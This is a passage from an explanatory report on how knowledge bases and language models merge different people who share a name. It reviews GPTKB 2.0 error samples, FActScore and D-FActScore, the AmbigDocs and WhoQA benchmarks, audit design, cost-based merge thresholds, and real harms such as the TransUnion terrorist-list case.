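Two shortcuts also affect which mentions are compared. The program processes many mentions at once to save time, so it could fail to compare two mentions of the same new entity and create duplicates. It therefore postpones similar labels unless they are already well established. Once a label has appeared more than 50 times with the same relation and has always led to the same entity, the program stops comparing and links it to that entity automatically. Hu and colleagues checked 100 of these automatic links and found them all correct.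 However, a rare namesake who appears with that relation later would be added to the better-known person's entry, and a sample of 100 would probably not include such a case.

### Removing the second search

Hu and colleagues tested the second search by building a smaller knowledge base of 2.3 million facts without it. Of 100 entities that should have been new, the program falsely merged 5 with existing ones (95 percent interval 2.2 to 11.2 percent). In another sample, the program merged all 100 mentions that belonged to existing entities, but 22 percent of these merges left duplicates of the same entity elsewhere in the knowledge base (15.0 to 31.1 percent).

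The duplicates arise when five other law faculties fill the list of candidates. GPT-5-mini then rightly answers "none of the above", and the program creates a second entry for a faculty that already has one.

Hu and colleagues write that the second search could have caught the false merges, but their procedure runs it only on mentions that the first search labels as new, so it can add merges but can't undo one. It might prevent some false merges indirectly, because fewer duplicates leave more room for the right candidate in the first search's results. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a second search prevents false splits, but weaker evidence that it prevents false merges.

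### Error rates and ambiguous names

Hu and colleagues also manually checked four samples of 100 decisions from the full knowledge base. The intervals below are Wilson intervals calculated from their counts.

| Decision | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Merged a mention with an entity of the same label | 98 of 100 | 93.0–99.4% |
| Merged an alias with an entity of a different label | 91 of 100 | 83.8–95.2% |
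| Kept two entities with the same label apart | 100 of 100 | 96.3–100% |
| Left no duplicate among the 20 most similar labels | 95 of 100 | 88.8–97.8% |

One of the two false merges under the same label involved Eleonora Gonzaga (1493–1550), the mother of Guidobaldo II della Rovere, duke of Urbino. GPT-5.1 had named her as an influence on him. The program merged her with a later Eleonora Gonzaga, who married Emperor Ferdinand II in 1622. The dates rule out a match, but neither the eliciting fact nor the description of the empress included any dates.

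An error rate of 2 percent is weak evidence of how often namesakes are merged, because most names in such a sample belong to only one entity, and a same-label merge cannot join two namesakes if only one entity has the label. In GPTKB 2.0, 8.3 percent of entities share a label. If the same proportion of merges involved an ambiguous label, and all the errors were in those merges, an overall error rate of 2 percent would mean an error rate of 24 percent on ambiguous labels. With only two errors in the sample, the interval for that rate would be 7 to 84 percent.

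Random sampling of merges also favours well-known entities, because each additional mention of an entity creates another merge. About 84 percent of the entities occur fewer than five times and, based on the published totals, account for at most about a tenth of all merges. Entities that occur only once have no merges. A random sample is therefore least likely to include the people most at risk.

The sample of same-label pairs can't make up for this, because it contains only pairs that the program kept apart. If the false merge had left the two Eleonoras with a single entry, they would not be in the sample.

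Giordano and colleagues sampled each type of decision separately and hid from the annotator which decision the program had made. They found that 78 percent of merges were correct (interval 66 to 89 percent). Most of the errors merged related but distinct things, such as the German word for "sun god" with the god Shamash. The 78 percent figure is not directly comparable with Hu and colleagues' figures, because it comes from different models and from narrow topics such as ancient Babylon, where many entities are closely related.

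Their program also has a cautious setting, which offers an entity as a candidate only if its label is similar enough to the mention. This setting raised the share of correct merges from 73 to 87 percent, but the Babylon knowledge base grew from 662 entities to 1,104, largely because of duplicates. The setting does little to prevent the program from merging namesakes, because entities with exactly the same name are always offered as candidates.

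A false merge in the knowledge base also does not prove that GPT-5.1 conflates the two people in its memory. The smaller model made the final decision about Eleonora Gonzaga, and GPT-5.1 might describe both women correctly if the question distinguished them. The web interface in *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) shows the candidates and context behind each merge, which helps an auditor find suspicious cases to test on GPT-5.1.

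### Rules for choosing test pairs

An audit should start with people whose names match in any form that texts commonly use, including initials, missing middle names and alternative romanisations. For example, "A. Grosso" in a bibliography could be Andrea or Anna. Random misspellings matter less, because names one letter apart hardly ever led to merges in *When the Text Is Silent*.

The auditor should select names at random, then pairs within each name. If pairs are instead drawn at random from all same-label pairs in GPTKB 2.0, almost a quarter could be two law faculties, which are easy to tell apart by the names of their universities. If Hu and colleagues drew their pairs from all same-label pairs, their perfect score partly reflects such easy cases.

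A second pass should look for people who share a context but not a name. Searching by name will not find them. In *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, Gupta (2026) showed this for companies by testing seven blocking methods on 114,230 recipients of US government contracts and measuring the share of known parent–subsidiary pairs that each method kept.

| Blocking method | Identical names | Names with a distinctive word in common | No distinctive word in common |
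|---|---|---|---|
| Soundex | 97.3% | 36.0% | 0.3% |
| Four-letter fragments | 97.8% | 78.8% | 2.8% |
| Similarity search on names | 99.9% | 78.7% | 2.9% |
| Postcode or city, ignoring names | 0.9% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| All seven methods together | 100.0% | 91.0% | 6.8% |

All the methods combined still missed 93.2 percent of the pairs whose names had no distinctive word in common. Gupta concludes that candidates for such pairs have to come from outside evidence, such as ownership filings. A parent company and its subsidiary are different entities with a real connection, so the comparison with people is only an analogy. But Martin Bernklau and the defendants in his court reports present the same difficulty.

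For pairs of people, the outside evidence could be news articles, court reports, staff lists or project pages that name both. An article that names ten people yields 45 pairs, and a thousand such articles yield up to 45,000. A sensible way to shorten the list is to favor pairs who repeatedly appear together in different roles, such as reporter and defendant or whistleblower and suspect. Pairs in which one person is much better known than the other should also get priority, given the overshadowing experiments.

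Both passes should include people without an encyclopedia page, whom test sets built from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages leave out. GPTKB 2.0 can suggest some of them, but the auditor has to confirm that they exist, because testing a model on an invented namesake would confuse conflation with invention. When Hu and colleagues checked entities missing from Wikidata, they verified 90.5 percent, found another 4.9 percent plausible, and found no supporting evidence for the remaining 4.6 percent.

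University directories, professional registers and publication lists are better sources for obscure people. D'Angelo and van Eck used an official database of Italian professors to check who wrote which publications. Author identifiers such as ORCID can help too, but they cover some countries and fields much better than others.

The audit also needs pairs of unrelated people for comparison, but they should be a minority, because almost any model would look safe on a test set of mostly random pairs. In Gupta's tests, one standard name-matching method wrongly linked 0.0 percent of random non-matching pairs, 3.2 percent of non-matching pairs that shared a blocking key, and 4.6 percent of those that shared a distinctive word.

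For the same reason, auditors should calculate a separate error rate for each pass. *Proceedings of Statistics Canada Symposium 2016* similarly recommends checking linked records with a separate sample for each blocking procedure that produced matches. Each sample must be large enough to support the conclusion. If an auditor tests 100 pairs of namesakes and finds no conflation, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 380 pairs with no errors.

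## Checking a model's answers for merged people

Once an auditor has collected the model's answers about the chosen pairs, someone has to decide which answers merge two people. The usual way to check a biography is to verify each fact separately, but the Dick Hanley paragraph passes that check even though it merges two people. A check for conflation must also confirm that all the facts are true of the same person.

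### Checking facts one at a time

The best-known measure of this kind comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. It breaks a text into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each state one piece of information. The score is the share of these facts that a knowledge source, such as Wikipedia, supports. For a text y with a list of atomic facts A and a knowledge source C:

FS(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ 1[C supports a]

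Here |A| is the number of facts, and the sum is over every fact a in A. The bracket equals 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. A model's overall score is the average over all its texts, excluding prompts it declines to answer.

FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source's information does not conflict or overlap. Pages on two Dick Hanleys break the last assumption because they give two birth years for one name. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, used FActScore's labels to mark individual names and dates as true or false, but a namesake's date could still be marked true.

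What FActScore misses depends on how much of the source the checker searches. Min and colleagues' automatic version searches only the page of the person in the prompt. If that person is the swimmer, the coach's date of death lowers the score but counts the same as an invented date. The check also requires knowing in advance which Hanley the text is about, and a prompt that gives only the name doesn't identify which one.

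### Checking facts one person at a time

Chiang and Lee changed the measure so that facts about one apparent person must all be true of one real person. Their version, D-FActScore, works in four steps.

1. Break the text into atomic facts.
2. Group the facts that a reader with no outside knowledge would take to be about the same person.
3. Link each group to the real person whose page supports the largest share of its facts.
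4. Check every fact in the group against that person's page only.

If Aᵢ is the i-th group of facts and Cᵢ is the page of the person linked to it, the score is:

D-FS(y) = (1/|A|) × Σᵢ Σ 1[Cᵢ supports a]

The inner sum runs over the facts in group Aᵢ, and the outer sum adds up the groups.

Suppose a singer and a petroleum engineer are both called Daniel Reed, and a model writes: "Daniel Reed is a British petroleum engineer. He was born in Leeds in 1961 and studied in Aberdeen. He joined an oil company in 1985, designed drilling equipment and won an industry medal in 2004." A reader would take all eight facts to be about one man, so the facts form one group.

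| Fact | Engineer's page | Singer's page | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Petroleum engineer | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| Born in Leeds | No | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Born in 1961 | No | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Studied in Aberdeen | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| Joined an oil company in 1985 | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| Designed drilling equipment | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| Won a medal in 2004 | No | No | 0 | 0 |
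| **Total** | **5 of 8** | **3 of 8** | **87.5%** | **62.5%** |

The engineer's page supports more of the facts, so the group is linked to him. The two facts that belong to the singer account for the 25-point difference between the scores. The medal lowers both scores by 12.5 points because neither page mentions it. Distinguishing conflation from apparent invention requires both scores.

If the model had said there were two Daniel Reeds and given Leeds and 1961 to the singer, the facts would form two groups and both scores would be 87.5 percent. In a real example from Chiang and Lee, one model described two men called Joseph F. Smith, a church president born in 1838 and a Pennsylvania politician born in 1920, and the paragraph scored 87 percent on both measures. The paragraph that combined three John Hemmings scored 100 percent on FActScore and 71 percent on D-FActScore.

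D-FActScore links each group to the person it fits best, even if the user asked about someone else. An accurate biography of the engineer would therefore score 100 percent as an answer to a question about the singer. When a question specifies a person, the auditor should choose that person's page in advance. NameRank takes a similar approach by giving no credit for the wrong person. The example scores only 37.5 percent when measured against the singer's page.

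The difference between the scores can also overstate conflation, because a fact about the right person may appear only on another page. Min and colleagues found that Wikipedia mentions Zamfir Arbore's work for *Românul* on the page for *Românul* but not on his own page. FActScore checked against all of Wikipedia would accept that fact, but D-FActScore would reject it.

In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) propose adding a description to each fact instead. Their example is a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. "Ann Jansson won a medal" looks true because another Ann Jansson won one, while "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer, won a medal" does not. The description has to be short. If it also included her birth date and club, a checker might reject a true fact because the article that confirms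 it doesn't mention those details.

### Results for Llama, Tulu and ChatGPT

Chiang and Lee built their test set, AmbigBio, from 500 names chosen at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name. Each name belonged to 4.6 people on average. Human annotators judged 300 biographies of about 21 facts each, 100 from each of three models. Before looking at any Wikipedia page, they had to decide how many people a biography seemed to describe.

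| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Difference | Difference with automatic scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (March 2023) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 | 8.9 |

Llama ranks above Tulu by 2.9 points on FActScore but below it by 4.8 on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama copied more sentences from the retrieved passages, which made individual facts accurate, while Tulu was better at distinguishing between the people. ChatGPT's biographies nearly always made clear how many people they described, so some of its 6.2 points may come from facts that appear on a different Wikipedia page.

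The last column gives the results when GPT-3.5 grouped the facts and ChatGPT checked them. This automatic method ranked the models in the same order as the humans did, but it found only about half of Llama's difference and less than half of ChatGPT's. So it is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often they merge people.

Human judgments were imperfect too. Two annotators checked the same ten biographies from each model. They agreed at least 90 percent of the time on how many people a biography described, but only 74.4 percent of the time on whether a fact in Llama's biographies was supported.

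### Questions with several right answers

AmbigDocs and WhoQA test the same problem with short questions. Both give the model documents about several people who share a name and ask for a fact that differs among them, such as birthplace.

AmbigDocs, by Lee and colleagues, has 36,098 questions about 102,624 people, places and things. It sorts responses into the complete, ambiguous and merged answers described earlier, partial answers, which identify some of the namesakes correctly but omit others, and missing answers. One question asks when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. Llama-2-7b answered that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838.

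The table gives the share of each type of answer in percent, when the documents were the correct ones for each namesake.

| Model | Complete | Partial | No answer | Ambiguous | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 26.9 | 32.1 | 4.7 | 15.2 | 21.0 |
| Mistral-7b | 32.8 | 41.9 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 18.9 |
| Llama-2-13b | 12.9 | 33.7 | 7.7 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.0 | 47.4 | 6.5 | 18.9 | 20.2 |
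| GPT-4 | 38.9 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 12.0 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4 with two examples | 58.6 | 24.0 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 12.8 |

GPT-4 gave a complete answer more than five times as often as GPT-3.5, but without examples in the prompt it merged people just as often. Adding two examples of complete answers cut its merged answers from 21.0 to 12.8 percent. At least some of the merging therefore came from how the model wrote its answer rather than from limits on what it could work out from the documents.

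A program assigned these labels by searching the text for each answer and each full name. It agreed well with a human judge, but it didn't check which name went with which answer. If a model swapped the two senators' dates, the program would label the answer complete, even though a swap is clearly conflation. Lee and colleagues found no swaps in 600 answers they read, so the missing check probably had little effect on their results.

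*Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) presents WhoQA, a set of 5,152 questions with an average of 3.25 different answers each. One question asks for the occupation of George Washington, a name shared by the president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. The researchers gave each model one document at a time, then all the documents together, and then all of them with examples and a warning that the documents conflicted. They measured the percentage of correct answers.

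| Model | One document | All documents | All documents with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97.9 | 36.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 95.9 | 28.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.8 | 83.8 | 86.1 |

These figures do not measure how often the models merged people. Pham, Ngo and colleagues read up to 100 responses per model that contained none of the correct answers. GPT-3.5 declined to answer in 99 percent of them, often asking which person the question was about. Qwen declined in only 8 percent and often picked one person without mentioning the others.

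WhoQA also counts an answer as correct if it includes everything on the list. "George Washington was a president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist" would therefore pass, although AmbigDocs would classify it as merged. Neither a high nor a low WhoQA score shows whether a model merges people.

### Newer models

All of the models above are out of date. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested somewhat newer ones on 1,000 AmbigDocs questions, with and without the documents.

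| Model | From memory | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.3% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0% | 51.5% |

An auditor can't infer from the memory results that a model merged people, because an answer counted as correct only if it covered every namesake. Wang and colleagues report that models working from memory tended to give just one valid answer. A model that accurately described the best-known Michael Jordan and ignored the others would fail without having merged anyone.

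Only small tests of conflation itself exist for 2026 models. In *When Names Cross Scripts*, a model called Sol correctly judged four of the five pairs of people with identical names when given historical sources, and declined to judge the fifth. With so few pairs, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 38 to 96 percent.

*Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) describes a system that had to write about the Greek ambassador Christos P. Panagopoulos, although a general search mostly returned results about a physicist with the same name. The system went through 245 search results and kept 25 sources, none of them about the physicist. It told the men apart by middle initial, birthplace, legal education and diplomatic career. This is a single successful case, but someone who knew linkage theory would have chosen much the same evidence.

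### Testing memory alone

Each of these benchmarks can supply names and questions for a test of memory, and WhoQA alone generated about 293,000 questions before filtering. Removing the documents isn't enough to test for conflation, though, because a wrong answer could also come from ignorance or invention. The design proposed below, which is not an established method, combines the benchmarks with the description test for merged storage.

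The auditor needs several confirmed facts about each person that the other person doesn't share and that nobody could guess from a description. Search must be switched off. Each question should go into a new conversation, several times over, because models can give different answers to the same question. For the two Daniel Reeds, the questions would be:

- **The bare name.** "Tell me about Daniel Reed." This shows which person the model prefers and whether it mixes the two.
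- **The name with a description.** "Where and when was the petroleum engineer Daniel Reed born?", followed by the same question about the singer. The model should be free to say that it doesn't know.
- **A fact that only the namesake has.** "What was the petroleum engineer Daniel Reed's first album?" A model that separates the two should say that it knows of no album by the engineer, or that the user may mean the singer.
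- **An invented namesake.** "Where and when was the botanist Daniel Reed born?", after the auditor has checked that no such botanist exists.

A model that answers the album question with the singer's first album may not have merged the two people. The word "album" points to the singer, so the model may have assumed that the user made a mistake. Giving the singer's birth year for the engineer is stronger evidence of a merge, because everyone has a birth year and a question about it contains no hint of the singer.

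The answers make sense only in combination.

| Bare name | Engineer | Invented botanist | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer's facts | Engineer's facts | Declines | The model knows both men and assumes the better-known one |
| A mixture | Engineer's facts | Declines | The model has stored the men separately but merges them when the question is vague |
| Singer's facts | Declines | Declines | The model doesn't know the engineer and does not merge him |
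| Singer's facts | Singer's facts | Declines | The model merges the engineer with the singer |
| Singer's facts | Singer's facts | Singer's facts | The model ignores descriptions, so the test can't show whether it knows the engineer |
| Singer's facts | Facts that fit neither man | Facts that fit neither man | The model invents answers about people it doesn't know |

For the fourth row, the auditor should also ask the model about the engineer's career. If the model correctly describes the equipment he designed but gives him the singer's birthplace, it has learned about both men and is combining them, which suggests merged storage. If it can't describe his career, the singer's facts may be filling a gap, and the conflated answer doesn't suggest merged storage.

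A wrong answer can also match the namesake by chance. Suppose a guessing model would give the singer's birth year one time in 40 and his birthplace one time in 50. If the guesses are independent, both would match only one time in 2,000. The auditor can estimate the rate for each answer by asking the model where and when engineers with other names were born and counting how often it answers Leeds or 1961. In record linkage, each of these rates is called a u-probability.

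### Errors in the reference data

If a database has merged the two Reeds, a biography that combines them will match it, and an accurate biography of either man will look incomplete. Merged publication records, such as those that inflated some researchers' citation counts, would have this effect. D-FActScore works only if the source keeps people apart, and Chiang and Lee point out that this is hard outside Wikipedia. To check a biography of a doctoral student, for example, someone would first have to work out which LinkedIn profile belongs with which list of papers.

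Missing pages cause a different error. If a third Daniel Reed won the medal but has no page, his medal looks invented. Min and colleagues took 30 claims that Wikipedia didn't support, all about little-known people, and found 3 of them confirmed elsewhere on the web.

### A judge with the same confusion

Auditors often use a language model to judge the answers, and it may mix up the same people as the model being checked. Wikipedia describes Samuel Oboh as a Canadian architect, but Min and colleagues found that some of their automatic judges accepted the statement that he is Nigerian, apparently because of his name. This happened even when the judge was given retrieved passages.

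The judge in Li and Shi's NameRank study is allowed to verify facts from its own knowledge as well as the reference answer. The method in *Molecular Facts* also relies on a model's knowledge, since it starts by asking GPT-4 whether it knows of several people with the name. Neither method is safe for checking answers about obscure people, because a judge that has itself merged two people may miss the error. Human judges can also make mistakes. Min and colleagues' annotators disagreed in one case because they had two different people in mind, Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso.

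Instructions can make a judge merge records too readily. The prompt in *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) requires a model to call two database records the same entity if it finds no conflict between them. A 14-billion-parameter model reached an F1 score of 98.23 percent with an automatically improved version of this prompt. By the logic of match weights, however, finding no conflict is weak evidence of a match when the records share a common name and contain few other details. A judge following this rule would have merged the two Eleonora Gonzagas in GPTKB 2.0, because the text gave no dates that could conflict.

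A safer judge would receive a separate file on each person and decide whether each fact fits one, the other, both or neither. The auditor can test this judge by putting a namesake's facts into accurate biographies and counting how many it finds.

That test should also include accurate biographies, because false alarms matter more when merges are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers merge two people, and the judge catches 90 percent of those but also flags 2 percent of the rest. It would then flag 90 merged answers and 198 that merge no one. The apparent rate would be 2.9 percent instead of 1 percent, and more than two thirds of the flagged answers would be false alarms.

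### Samples too small for a rare error

Adding more pairs of people to an audit provides more information than adding more questions about the same pairs. An audit that asks ten questions about each of 100 pairs produces 1,000 answers, but a model that merges a pair will probably do so in several of its ten answers. If answers about the same pair have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 answers provide only about as much information as 180 independent ones.

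Comparing two models takes even larger samples. An auditor needs roughly 1,100 pairs for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between one that merges 2 percent of pairs and one that merges 4 percent, using the standard formula for comparing two proportions and assuming separate samples. The 100 biographies per model that Chiang and Lee's annotators read were enough to detect Llama's large difference but would be too few for errors this rare.

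### Counting pairs and counting people

Researchers often evaluate record linkage by checking pairs of records. An auditor can check a model's answers the same way by treating each fact as a record. Pairwise precision is the share of the pairs of facts the model attributes to one person that do belong to one person, so false merges lower it. Pairwise recall is the share of all pairs belonging to one person that the model also attributes to one person, so false splits lower it.

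An audit needs both numbers, because a model that treated every mention as a new person would never merge anyone but would split anyone mentioned more than once. The two numbers serve the same purposes as purity and inverse purity in the tests by Sakata and colleagues.

In the Daniel Reed biography, four facts are true only of the engineer and two only of the singer. These six facts form 15 pairs, and the biography attributes both facts in every pair to the same man. Only seven pairs belong together, six from the engineer's facts and one from the singer's, so pairwise precision is 7/15, or 47 percent. Recall is 100 percent because the biography doesn't split any pair that belongs together.

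Pairwise scores can differ greatly from a count of the people affected, because a person with 100 facts contributes 4,950 pairs, while a person with three facts contributes only three pairs.

| Case | Pairwise precision | People not merged |
|---|---|---|
| One celebrity with 100 facts is correct, but ten pairs of obscure namesakes with three facts each are all merged | 98.2% | 1 of 21 |
| Two celebrities with 100 facts each are merged, but 98 obscure people with three facts each are correct | 50.5% | 98 of 100 |

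A model can merge every obscure person in the test and still have an excellent pairwise score. An audit of long-tail entities should therefore report the share of people merged, separately for well-known and obscure people. Pairwise scores are still useful for comparing the results with those of linkage programs.

Counting people requires a rule for how many wrong facts make a merge. If one is enough, a guessed birth year that happens to match a namesake's can count as conflation. If two are required, a biography that is accurate except for a namesake's criminal conviction will not count. D-FActScore needs no such rule because it gives every fact the same weight. In a biography of 20 facts, the conviction therefore lowers the score by five points, as much as a wrong birthplace would.

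## What a false merge costs and where to set the threshold

A man can lose his job if his biography includes someone else's criminal conviction, but including someone else's birthplace seldom does much harm. Fellegi and Sunter left the user to decide which error rates are tolerable. The user can set thresholds that reflect the harm by assigning a weight to each kind of error.

### Deriving the thresholds

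Let p be the probability that two mentions refer to the same person. A false merge costs F and a false split costs S. Abstaining costs A whichever answer is true, because a clerk has to review the pair or a user has to ask again. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected costs are:

- **Merge:** (1 − p) × F
- **Separate:** p × S
- **Abstain:** A

Merging has a lower expected loss than abstaining when (1 − p) × F is less than A, so when p is above 1 − A/F. Separating has a lower expected loss than abstaining when p × S is less than A, so when p is below A/S. Abstaining has the lowest expected loss when p is between these two limits.

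With F = 100, S = 5 and A = 1, the limits are 0.99 and 0.20. These costs are illustrative, and the limits depend only on their ratios. In the example of the two engineers, the match probability was 0.997, 0.60 or 0.13, depending on the assumptions.

| Match probability | Cost of merging | Cost of separating | Cost of abstaining | Cheapest decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.997 | 0.30 | 4.99 | 1 | Merge |
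| 0.60 | 40 | 3 | 1 | Abstain |
| 0.13 | 87 | 0.65 | 1 | Separate |

At 0.60, the two mentions probably refer to the same person, but merging them would still be the worst choice. If abstaining were impossible, separating them would be better, because the threshold for merging would be F/(F + S), or about 0.95.

The 0.997 came from treating the field and the city as independent evidence. But petroleum engineers cluster in oil cities, and allowing for this reduced the figure to 0.97, which is below the threshold for merging. Counting the same evidence twice can therefore change the decision even for a rare name.

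The limits also translate into match weights. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000,000, a pair needs a total weight of about 26.6 to be merged and is kept separate below about 17.9. Each doubling of F raises the merge threshold by about one point. If a false merge is ten times as harmful, the threshold rises by only 3.3 points. Agreement on the city added 5.1 points when it was independent evidence, so one more independent fact can be enough to meet the stricter threshold.

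### Different uses need different limits

The cost of a false merge depends on which fact it transfers and how people use that fact. These illustrative costs show how far the limits can move.

| Use | F | S | A | Merge above | Separate below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a criminal conviction to a biography | 1,000 | 5 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.20 |
| Adding a former employer to a biography | 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
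| Counting the people on a list | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Warning a doctor of an allergy in a record that may be the patient's | 5 | 100 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

At a probability of 0.997, a biography could include the employer but should leave out the conviction, even if both come from the same article. In the allergy case, a probability of 0.13 is too high to ignore, so the doctor should ask the patient.

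A false merge often harms someone other than the person who chooses the threshold. A company saves money by checking less, while the person harmed may never have dealt with the company. If the company counts only its own costs, it will set F too low.

### A car buyer on a terrorist list

Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealer in Dublin, California, in 2011. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021) reports that the dealer refused him credit because his name was on the government's "terrorist list". He and his wife bought a car that day in her name only, according to the Federalist Society's summary of the case.

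The refusal came from a product that the credit bureau TransUnion sold to businesses, which the Supreme Court described in its 2021 opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. Software compared only a customer's first and last names with a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. If both names matched, TransUnion marked the credit report with a "potential match". Thousands of law-abiding Americans share a first and last name with someone on the list.

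A match on name alone is far too weak for such a use. In the engineers' example, a rare name gave a match probability of about 1 in 11, and a common name about 1 in 2,000. Both are below even the limit for separating records.

Fellegi and Sunter's method sends a possible link to a clerk, who can look for more evidence. TransUnion's "potential match" sounds like the same category, but the alert went to a car dealer, whose easiest response was to refuse the sale, so for Ramirez it had the effect of a merge. Setting a pair aside helps only if the person who receives it is able and willing to resolve it.

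Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. A jury awarded each of them nearly $1,000 for violations of the law and more than $6,000 in punitive damages, about $60 million in all. An appeals court reduced the total to $40 million, and the Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses had suffered a concrete harm.

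The ruling concerns who may sue in federal court, so it doesn't show that the other 6,332 alerts were harmless. But it separates an error in a file from one that someone has acted on. Merged storage in a model is similar to an error in a file until the model writes an answer that someone reads, although any user can prompt that answer at any time.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) later addressed the practice in an advisory opinion, *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), which covers reports that assign information to a consumer solely because the first and last names are identical or similar. The bureau's director at the time said in the CFPB's *Statement regarding the advisory opinion to curb false identity matching* that this falls well below the Fair Credit Reporting Act's requirement of reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy".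 The CFPB withdrew the opinion in May 2025, but the act still applies, and the director had said that courts were already interpreting the act this way.

### Voters and historical records

A shared name and birth date is much better evidence than a shared name alone, but in a large file many pairs can still match on both by chance. Suppose 2,000 voters share a name and their births are spread evenly over 60 years. They form almost two million pairs, and about 91 will share a birth date by chance.

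In *One Person, One Vote*, Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) had to allow for such coincidences when they estimated that about one in 4,000 voters voted twice in the 2012 US presidential election. An audit suggested that the true rate might be lower because some electronic records wrongly showed that a person had voted.

Goel and colleagues also examined a proposal to delete the older of any two registrations that shared a name and birth date. Using data from states that also shared social security numbers, they found that this could impede about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented. The Stanford Policy Lab's *One Person, One Vote* connects the result with the Interstate Crosscheck Program, through which states compared their voter lists.

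Some of those 300 votes may be lost to correct links rather than false merges. A voter who is registered in two states and votes only once, using the older registration, would lose that vote if the older registration were deleted. The harm therefore depends on what a state does with a match as well as on whether the match is correct. A state that wrote to both addresses before deleting anything would make the same linking errors but do less harm.

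When historians link old censuses, false links damage their conclusions rather than the people in the records, most of whom are dead. Historians often measure intergenerational income elasticity, which describes how closely sons' incomes follow their fathers'. A false link pairs a father with a stranger's son. If 20 percent of links are false and the incomes in those pairs are unrelated, a true elasticity of 0.5 will appear to be about 0.4, making the country look more socially mobile than it was.

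In *How Well Do Automated Linking Methods Perform?*, Bailey, Cole and colleagues (2020) found that linking problems lowered this estimate by up to 29 percent in a case study of US data. An earlier version of the paper put the effect of prominent algorithms at up to 20 percent. Bailey and colleagues recommend focusing more on reducing false links and less on increasing the number of matches.

Other historians are more optimistic. *Automated Linking of Historical Data* reports that several automated methods had false positive rates below 5 percent, though methods that make fewer false links also find fewer true ones. Researchers can choose how to balance the two, and if they know the error rate, they can partly correct an average for it. But a low average error rate doesn't help a person whom a credit bureau has wrongly labelled a terrorist.

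### How one false merge spreads

A false merge also does more damage when links form a chain. If the first mention matches the second and the second matches the third, all three must refer to the same person. A program that applies this logic joins whole groups of mentions, so one wrong link can merge everything known about two people.

Suppose a collection of texts mentions the singer Daniel Reed 50 times and the engineer Daniel Reed 50 times, and a program has grouped each man's mentions correctly. The program could still wrongly link any of the 2,500 pairs that take one mention from each group, and a single false link merges the two men. If each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false link, independently of the others, the chance of a merge is 22 percent. If each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance, it is 92 percent.

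Real errors are not independent, so these figures are not predictions. But they show why an error rate that is very low when counted by pair can be high when counted by person. They also show that long biographies need protection, because each new mention is another chance of a false link.

A merged entry makes the next false merge more likely. Once the entry contains both men's cities, a passage about a third Daniel Reed can agree with either one. The chance of a coincidental agreement rises from 2 percent to about 4 percent, and a program that still uses the old figure overstates the weight by one point. If the entry combines people from ten cities, the program overstates the weight by about 3.3 points.

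A program can require a new mention to fit the whole group, not just one member, and it can refuse to join groups that contain a clear conflict, such as two birth years. It can also raise F as the groups get larger, because a wrong link between two isolated mentions misplaces a fact or two, while one between two long biographies affects every later answer about either man.

A language model has no explicit links, so this kind of chain occurs in knowledge bases and publication databases rather than in model memory. A model's error could still spread through its readers. If people repeat a false summary on web pages, those pages may become search results and training text for later systems, and the two people will then appear together in documents that seem independent. This could plausibly make a false merge harder to correct, though none of the cases below documents it.

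### Other people's crimes

Several people have sued over AI summaries that attributed someone else's criminal record to them. None of the three cases below has produced a final ruling on the merits. All three involve search engines, so they don't show how often a model makes the same mistake when it answers without search.

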